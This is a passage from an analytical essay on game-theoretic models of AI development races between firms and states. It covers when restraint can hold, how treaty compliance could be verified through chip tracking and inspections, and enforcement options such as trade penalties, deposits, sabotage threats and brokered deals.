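Detection may also be a matter of luck. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a condition for any number of actors who all stop cooperating after the first alarm. Let G be what one actor gains in a round by cheating while the rest cooperate, v what it loses per round once cooperation ends, and ψ the chance that its cheating raises an alarm. Restraint then holds if

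(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv

for every actor. In the two-firm table G and v are both 2. A 50% chance of detection therefore raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.67, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.91.

The formula implies that cooperation can last even in the large groups that Olson thought would fail. In the earlier example, an actor who showed restraint gave up 15 units and produced 100 for the group. In a group of a million, G is almost 15 and v is 85, so with δ at 0.9 a 2% chance of detection is enough to sustain cooperation. But all million actors would have to abandon cooperation whenever they caught one cheat, and Dasdan assumes that there are no false alarms. If one member in 10,000 slipped by accident each round, there would be 100 slips. With a 2% chance of noticing each, cooperation would have an 87% chance of ending in the first round. Large groups therefore need penalties that fall on the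 individual cheat, which Olson's selective incentives provide.

Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't make it likely. Both firms racing forever is an equilibrium at every value of δ. According to a set of results known as the folk theorem, players who are patient enough and can observe one another well enough can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Many of these patterns are bad. For example, patient firms could settle into an arrangement where one always holds back and the other races every second round. They would average 1.5 and 4 respectively, and the exploited firm would accept this because permanent racing would give it only 1. A strong state could likewise threaten a permanent race to hold a weak one to a bad treaty.

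The repeated-game model also depends on the next round being like the current one, but a technology race may instead end in a lasting lead or a disaster.

### An early model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, in which a single disaster ends the game for every team. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

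If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of overtaking the others by the same amount however many there are. But the added danger makes the team worse off only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely when there are more teams.

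Better information usually makes things worse. With e at 1 and μ at 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Teams that know their capability is low cut safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, while a leader with a large margin can be careful without losing the lead.

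Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner among many teams is rarely a weak one. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 6, the probability of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

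Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's choice, so no team can enforce restraint by threatening to race.

### Speeds, safety and disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their development speeds at every moment and react to each other. Each firm can choose any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. Its capability is the total of its past progress, and development costs nothing. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

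A disaster can strike at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up.

Until then, a firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profit at the rate

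e^(αA_i − βA_j).

α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r higher than α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g with no risk, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, the whole future is worth

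1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. When the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

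Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, r is 15%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing is then worth 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth less if the hazard is above 0.5 × 10%, or 5% a year.

### Three regions

The 5% mark shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could decide together. But each firm controls only its own speed, so they may not reach the outcome they both prefer.

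Pacing can be an equilibrium whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, a firm that breaks away faces the same danger as if both firms raced and earns at least as much, so it prefers to race.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 10% in the example. A leader that slows to the speed of safety can avoid danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth while the rival keeps racing. If both slowed, each would get (1 − g)β of that back because its rival would harm it less. So at some hazard levels, both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

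| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 7% | 10 | 8.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

At 3%, the firms have no coordination problem, since both are better off racing. Other people may still be worse off, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. At 7%, the firms do have a coordination problem, because racing costs each of them 1.7 years of current profit, yet a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Each needs a reason to expect the other to hold back, which an agreement could provide.

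Even at 12%, pacing may not happen if the firms start too late. If two equally capable firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, forgoing growth while the danger continues. With these figures and a constant hazard, they would accept a pause of up to about four years at a hazard of 12%, but only about 20 months at 7%. Because safety moves at half of full speed, each year of racing beyond the threshold takes a year of pausing to undo. Firms that had raced beyond it for two years would therefore still pause at 12% but keep racing at 7%.

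Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the two cutoffs would fall to 3% and 6%, and a hazard of 7% would rule out the racing strategy. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. When firms can also respond to past conduct, other equilibria exist, and some are no safer. If the hazard is constant in the middle region and the firms are patient enough, they can take turns developing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing, so the best outcome for the two firms is not the safest one.

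### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Firms often have internal systems more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study a version in which each new capability stays hidden for a time L before it becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

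If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can hold at any lag, because the danger alone makes racing unattractive. Between these values, provided the hazard stays below (1 − g)α at every distance, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. With the figures above and a constant hazard, this maximum is about 1 year at a hazard of 5.5%, 4.7 years at 7% and 14 years at 9%. Better monitoring matters most where the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. This version of the model leaves out disasters that begin inside a laboratory, because it assumes that hidden systems cause no risk until they are released.

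This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases the danger, but the two models differ in what rivals learn and when. Teams in the 2013 model learn one another's ability before making a single choice, so they take more risks when the contest is close. Firms in the 2026 model see what a rival has done and can still respond. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who confirms that a firm has slowed down will probably also learn how much progress it has made.

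Even information about conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop permanently. In the model, only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from pulling further ahead, both stop by a definite date. At that date, a firm left developing alone would rather stop, so whichever firm stops first knows that the other will follow. If news travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

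Trust matters too, because a rival might be the kind of firm that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study a case where each firm would stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

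### Two countries considering a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two countries to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely.

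Each country chooses once between racing and pausing. If both choose the same, the country ahead wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is how far luck can outweigh a lead. (P here is a probability, unlike in the repeated game.) This is a logistic contest function, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning. Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues set at 85% after reviewing expert surveys.

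A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C to both countries. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

where q is its chance of losing when both choose the same. If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other, so either mutual racing or mutual restraint can last. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the result.

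A large lead can also push the country behind to race even when the leader pauses. If Δ is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the country behind has only a 5% chance of winning when both pause, but an 18% chance if it races while the leader pauses. With C at 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the country behind still races. An agreement between unequal countries may therefore have to offer the weaker one more than safety.

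Like Fudenberg and Koh, Roussel and colleagues find a middle range where restraint and racing can both last. But the countries in their model cannot respond to a broken promise, so restraint in that range depends on each expecting the other to pause. The model also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. One country always wins in the end, so a "moratorium" amounts to slower and perfectly safe development rather than a permanent halt.

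### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played an online game as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After round five, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

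Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of risk appetite would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In the main sample of 338 participants, people in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe an average of 56% of the time from round two onwards. The average was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

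The other findings are less secure because they come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. In a regression that also accounted for race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the copying effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

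The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the regression also included first-round choices (p = 0.048). After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

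Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% may have changed so little partly because all-safe and all-unsafe play are both stable at either level in a reduced version of the game, where each player always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so two Safe players expect 50 + 9 × 1, or 59 points each. If one of them switched to Unsafe, that player would expect 121.6 points before allowing for the setback. Switching does not raise the expected score if the maximum risk is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or 0.515. Two Unsafe players expect 68 points each before the setback, while one who switched to Safe would get 5.4. Switching to Safe does not raise the expected score if the maximum risk is at most 1 − 5.4/68, or 0.921. Both patterns are therefore stable between 0.515 and 0.921, which includes the 60% and 90% groups.

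Safe play should still spread more easily in the 90% group than in the 60% group. In a population of these two types, the tipping point between the stable outcomes is 68% Safe players when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% when it is 90%. The 10% group faced no dilemma, because two Unsafe players expected 61 points each, compared with 59 if both played safe.

When players can copy each other, playing Safe every time is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because someone who chooses Unsafe once and then copies an always-safe rival wins by half a step at little risk. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This strategy works partly because losers never suffer a setback, which makes finishing slightly behind the safest position. In a race towards a shared disaster, the loser would not be protected, so the experiment is better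 evidence about how people react to rivals than about whether they would avoid such a disaster.

### Many actors, newcomers and changing values

Most of these models have only two players. Fudenberg and Koh's argument that everyone stops by a definite date extends to any number of firms, but only if each sees immediately when another stops. More rivals can make joint restraint more valuable without making it easier to start. If the pacing example had three firms, each losing 10% a year to each rival's progress, racing together would bring no growth in profits, so all three would gain by pacing at any hazard above zero. But a leader that slowed down alone would still lose as much growth as with two firms, so racing would probably remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of about 10%.

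The model also assumes that no new firms can enter. If they could, the profits that established firms earned by pacing would attract them. Each newcomer would have to join the arrangement before it reached the safety threshold, and one that refused could cause the others to start racing again.

The models also assume that the actors' aims stay fixed, although competitive drift may change those aims. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, actors hold back because they fear a shared disaster. A gradual loss of leisure or art would not end anyone's profits, and when the hazard is zero, racing is the only outcome in the model. The race models therefore support hopes of restraining a dangerous technology more than hopes of restraining growth in general. The repeated game applies more widely because it needs no disaster, but each actor must still prefer joint restraint to joint racing.

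The most useful measurement for finding out which region a real race is in would be the effective hazard divided by 1 − g, the amount by which safety progress falls short of full speed. If this ratio is below α − β, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above α, only pacing is. Data on profits might give rough values for α and β. The hazard is much harder to estimate because it is the yearly chance of disaster from running ahead of safety, while the expert surveys that Roussel and colleagues used estimate the overall chance of a very bad outcome. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 10%, a hazard estimate of 4% to 11% a year would leave all three regions possible.

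## Whether cheating can be detected and punished

Rivals hold back only if they expect others to notice cheating and respond to it, unless the danger alone is enough to stop them. In the repeated-game formulas, the chance of detection was fixed, but inspectors can raise it by checking more often, which takes more resources. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the study of this problem to arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

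### The inspection game

Suppose a state gains 10 by breaking an agreement and pays a penalty of 50 if inspectors catch it. If they check a fraction p of the time and never miss a violation, cheating is worth 10 − 50p on average. This falls to zero at p = 0.2, so inspecting 20% of the time removes the incentive to cheat. If an inspection finds only half of violations, the rate has to be 40%. In general, for a gain G, a penalty F and a chance d that an inspection finds a violation, deterrence requires

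p × d ≥ G/F.

Deterrence can fail if the parties cap the penalty. With a cap of 15, perfect inspections would have to happen 67% of the time to deter cheating. Inspections that find only half of violations could not deter it however often they happened, because even constant checking would bring an average penalty of only 7.5. Deterrence can also fail if the gain from cheating is very large. If a decisive lead in AI were worth 1,000 and the penalty stayed at 50, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

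Early detection helps, because inspectors who stop a violation before it succeeds also take away the gain. The condition then becomes

p × d ≥ G/(G + F).

With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 50, inspectors would have to stop 95% of violations in time. That is demanding, but detecting violations late would not be enough even if inspectors caught every one. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) warns that discovering a banned training run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late.

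Inspectors who were sure that nobody cheated would stop checking to save money, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Suppose each inspection costs 1, always detects cheating, and saves the inspecting side 20 when it catches a violation. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is at least 5%. If the inspecting side decides afresh each time, the only equilibrium is for it to inspect 20% of the time and for the other side to cheat 5% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 100 would halve the rate of inspection but leave the rate of cheating at 5%.

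A treaty can avoid this by fixing the inspection rate and the budget in advance. If the rate is above 20%, the state does best never to cheat, and the inspectors keep checking even though they find nothing. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that leads the inspected party to obey the law even though it would break it if that were to its advantage.

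### When bad luck looks like cheating

Inspectors may also report violations that never happened. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells more than its quota, but also when demand is weak. The members agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete at full strength for a fixed number of periods and then return to their quotas.

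If the members of a cartel choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them ever cheats. Price wars still break out when demand is weak, although every member can work out that nobody cheated. The members have to go through with them, because a cartel that ignored low prices would let its members cheat without punishment.

The payoff table for two firms shows how expensive this can be. Suppose the payoffs are averages, so one bad round proves nothing, and the firms learn about each other only from an alarm. The alarm sounds with probability q if one firm races and with probability f if both hold back. After an alarm, both race for K rounds and then go back to restraint. With the table's payoffs, restraint is an equilibrium if

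1 − δ^K ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ(q − 2f)).

With δ at 0.9, q at 50% and f at 10%, each punishment has to last at least five rounds to deter cheating. At that length, the firms cooperate for ten rounds on average before a false alarm, so they spend a third of their time racing and each earns about 2.3 a round instead of 3. If the false alarm rate rose to 20%, even racing forever after the first alarm would not deter cheating.

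A second, independent alarm would help a great deal. If the firms punished only when both alarms sounded, they would respond to 25% of rounds with a real violation and 1% of rounds without one. Each punishment would have to last seven rounds, but punishments would start only about once every hundred rounds, so the firms would spend less than 7% of their time racing.

A price war that punishes cheating costs firms some profit and then ends. In an AI race, a punishment phase would mean several rounds of full-speed development, which might end in a lasting lead or a disaster. Penalties that fall only on the suspected cheater are safer, but someone has to impose them.

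### Who pays to punish

Punishing a cheat is itself a collective action problem. If one state imposes a trade embargo to protect a treaty that benefits ten, it bears the cost of the embargo but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each state would rather leave the punishment to the others.

People punish more than this reasoning predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token that someone contributed to a common project paid every member 0.4 tokens, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but lost the contributor 0.6. Participants played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. The chance to punish raised average contributions from about 19% of the tokens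 to about 58% in groups that changed every round, and from about 38% to 85% in groups that stayed together.

In a second experiment (2002) with 240 students, Fehr and Gächter never grouped the same two people twice, so nobody could gain later from punishing a free rider. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target. Even so, 84% of participants punished at least once. About three quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average contributors.

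But the targets in these experiments had little chance to retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let people punish those who had punished them, about a quarter of punishments drew retaliation. People became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the original kind of experiment in 16 cities and found that people in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, often punished generous contributors as well.

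States can almost always retaliate, so Nikiforakis's version resembles international politics more closely. The experiments are weak evidence about governments because they involved students playing for small sums, but they suggest that enforcement is more likely to last if punishers lose little by punishing and are hard to retaliate against.

### What inspectors can see of AI

Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide inspectors' work into two tasks: checking that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and making sure that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

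In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a hidden site must be for inspectors to miss it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Proposed agreements usually limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Among the proposals they compare, the strictest bans training above 10^24 operations and the two loosest ban it above 10^27. The last two columns below show how long a hidden site would take to reach those limits if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

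| Chips at the site | Power | How visible it is | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it on purpose | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container | 9.5 months | 790 years |

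Whether inspectors can catch cheats depends heavily on how high the limit is set. A site that could reach 10^27 operations within a year or two would be large enough to notice. A site with 1,000 chips could pass 10^24 operations in a month, and inspectors might never find it.

The evidence for these visibility estimates is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-chip line on a single program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It expects intelligence services to find sites of around 10,000 chips, but calls detection unclear at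 1,000 and expects it to be difficult below 100.

Another approach is to count chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. New chips are easier to follow because few firms can make them. One Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the necessary memory, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the processors. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, hidden stocks could come only from chips made before the agreement began.

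Some forecasts are more confident. In a summary of AI 2040, a scenario built around a verified deal between the United States and China, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99% of relevant computing power in large data centres that states could declare. But the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, says that its writers disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

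For declared chips, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently caught 40% of violations, about 5% would escape all six. If every violation that escaped one layer also escaped the others, 60% would go undetected. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

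*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one technical method for checking the work that a data centre's owner declares. An inspector records a timed digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data centre, without reading the data. If the inspector later asks, the owner must show that the declared work would produce exactly that traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

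### What stays hidden

Algorithmic progress is much harder to observe than chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms, and senior American officials said the result surprised them.

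Better algorithms also make the rules on chips less effective. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell threefold each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. Inspectors who could reliably find only sites with more than 10,000 chips would no longer be sure of finding it soon after the second year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in distributed training may let developers split one large training run across many small sites.

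Internal use of models is also hard to judge. A laboratory can use a finished model for its research without starting a new training run, and Daley notes that letting a model reason for longer can give it new abilities without extra training. Inspectors may see that the chips are in use and still not know how much better the laboratory's next system will be.

Closer inspection could answer some of these questions, but it would also expose secrets. Records that show whether a laboratory kept to a limit may also reveal how fast it runs experiments or which sites do military work. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access.

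Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. If there had been a hypothetical 20 suspicious tremors a year, three inspections would have covered 15% of them, and seven would have covered 35%. With a gain of 10 from cheating and a penalty of 50 for being caught, only seven inspections would have deterred it. But the gain and the penalty were political judgements, and each government could choose figures to suit its position.

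### Trade penalties and deposits

Daley suggests that proven violations should lead first to closer inspection and then to a loss of market access. Trade penalties don't require force, and they are unusually powerful for AI because the chip industry is concentrated. A few countries could cut a violator off from new chips by themselves, so each would be less able to leave the job to others. But their own firms would bear the cost, and an embargo cannot remove chips the violator already has. The violator could also retaliate by withholding something else. If it believed it was about to fall permanently behind, the embargo might even give it a reason to seize or destroy the chip factories.

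Hovi and colleagues suggested holding deposits in escrow to enforce climate treaties. This avoids the problem of who pays, because the violator has already handed over the money. But no state is likely to deposit as much as a decisive lead in AI would be worth. False alarms would also cause disputes. If inspectors wrongly found a violation in 2% of years, an innocent state would have a 33% chance of losing its deposit at least once in twenty years. It might then leave the agreement or take the sum from its accusers by other means. If the accusers received forfeited deposits, they would have a reason to make false accusations, so the money should stay with the holder or go to a neutral cause.

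### Threats to disable a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of enforcement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival control of the world, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea partly as a prediction. They argue that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead, so states will probably make such threats anyway and should try to make them stable.

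Unlike the other penalties, sabotage can take away what the cheater gained as well as harm the cheater. A state that expects to be the main victim of cheating also has a strong selfish reason to carry out the sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to disrupt it.

High stakes make false alarms especially dangerous. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough in 2% of years. Monitors detect this 90% of the time, but they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About 84% of alarms are then false. Suppose also that a state would lose 100 if the rival succeeded, and 10 if it sabotaged the rival and faced the response. The state does best to sabotage the rival whenever an alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. Here the chance is about 16%, so it does so after every alarm.

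In a scenario from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage leads to retaliation. A state that expects such an attack also has a reason to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably not last as hardware and algorithms improve, and that it risks nuclear escalation. The paper does not determine whether an unrestrained race would be riskier.

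States can damage data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, and that Iranian state media said one was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. The strikes were part of a war already under way, so they are weak evidence of whether a threat of sabotage would keep a rival from racing in peacetime. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience over threats of preventive war.

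### Brokered deals between laboratories

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a system that relies on rewards. A broker would help AI laboratories share chips, data and discoveries. Such deals are profitable but hard to arrange directly, so the laboratories would pay the broker a fee, which would fund research on making AI safe. The fee is "Pigouvian" after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others. Here the harm is that sharing brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time for safety research.

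Kapelko sets the fee for each deal at

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

λ is the rate at which safety research succeeds, τ the years of research before deployment and D the damage from a disaster. A deal multiplies the laboratories' value by k, and μ is the rate at which that value grows anyway. Suppose λ is 10% a year, τ is five years, μ is 20% a year, and a deal adds 2% to the laboratories' value. The deal brings deployment forward by about ten weeks and raises the chance of disaster by 1.2 percentage points. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the fee is about 12. Two laboratories worth 1,000 together gain 20 from the deal and would pay.

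A laboratory that went around the broker would lose its place in later deals. In this example, each laboratory earns 4 per deal after paying its half of the fee, so with one deal a year and a discount factor of 0.9, an excluded laboratory loses 36. Dodging the fee once saves it 6. The threat of exclusion is therefore enough to deter dodging if the broker notices at least one dodge in six, and the other members lose little when a laboratory is excluded. But two laboratories that already know how to work together might continue without the broker.

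The larger weakness is that a correct fee would prevent the deals when the possible damage is large. If a disaster would cost 2,000, the fee rises to 24 and the laboratories refuse the deal. With these figures, the broker collects money only if the damage is less than about 1.6 times the laboratories' combined value, and the disasters that worry people would be far larger. The race would then continue as before, and the safety fund would stay empty. A lower fee would raise money, but the deals it allowed would speed up the race.

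Kapelko notes that the plan could also fail because some safety research makes AI more capable. If too much of the funded work does so, additional deals cannot make up for it. Under stricter assumptions, any capability gain from this work makes a very large volume of deals counterproductive. Exclusion only enforces payment of the fee, so it does not punish racing. Government programmes could ignore the broker, and export controls make deals between American and Chinese laboratories very unlikely. A broker that worked only within one bloc would help that bloc move faster, which might alarm the other into racing harder or considering sabotage.

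### Tests with a known miss rate

Experiments could reduce much of this uncertainty. A team could set up or simulate hidden sites that break a proposed rule, and inspectors who don't know how many there are could try to find them. In the example with a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 50, inspectors had to stop 95% of violations in time. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty, they would have to find 59 hidden sites out of 59. They would also have to check many sites that follow the rule, because the Green and Porter model and the sabotage example both depend as much on false alarms as on misses.

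Daley wants rivals to run such tests jointly before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree on assumptions about how a cheat would behave, have the results independently replicated and publish ranges of uncertainty. Scientists from many countries did similar work for two decades before the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI is changing too fast to spend that long. IFP, an American think tank, recommends shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and one data centre that outsiders could verify completely. The tests would have to be repeated as algorithms improved, because a method that reliably finds 10,000 chips is of little use once a cheat needs only 1,000.

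Even if inspectors missed very few violations, governments might not punish the ones they found. A small agreement with real deposits and a limited term would provide some evidence of whether they would, especially if a powerful member broke a minor rule and the others had to decide whether to keep its deposit.

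## Whether enforcers can resist corruption and collusion

Before governments can punish a violation, an inspector has to report it, and the violator may pay the inspector to keep quiet. Enforcement can also fail without a bribe if the firms under inspection shape the rules to suit themselves, or if the enforcer's income comes to depend on the growth it is supposed to limit.

### The price of an honest report

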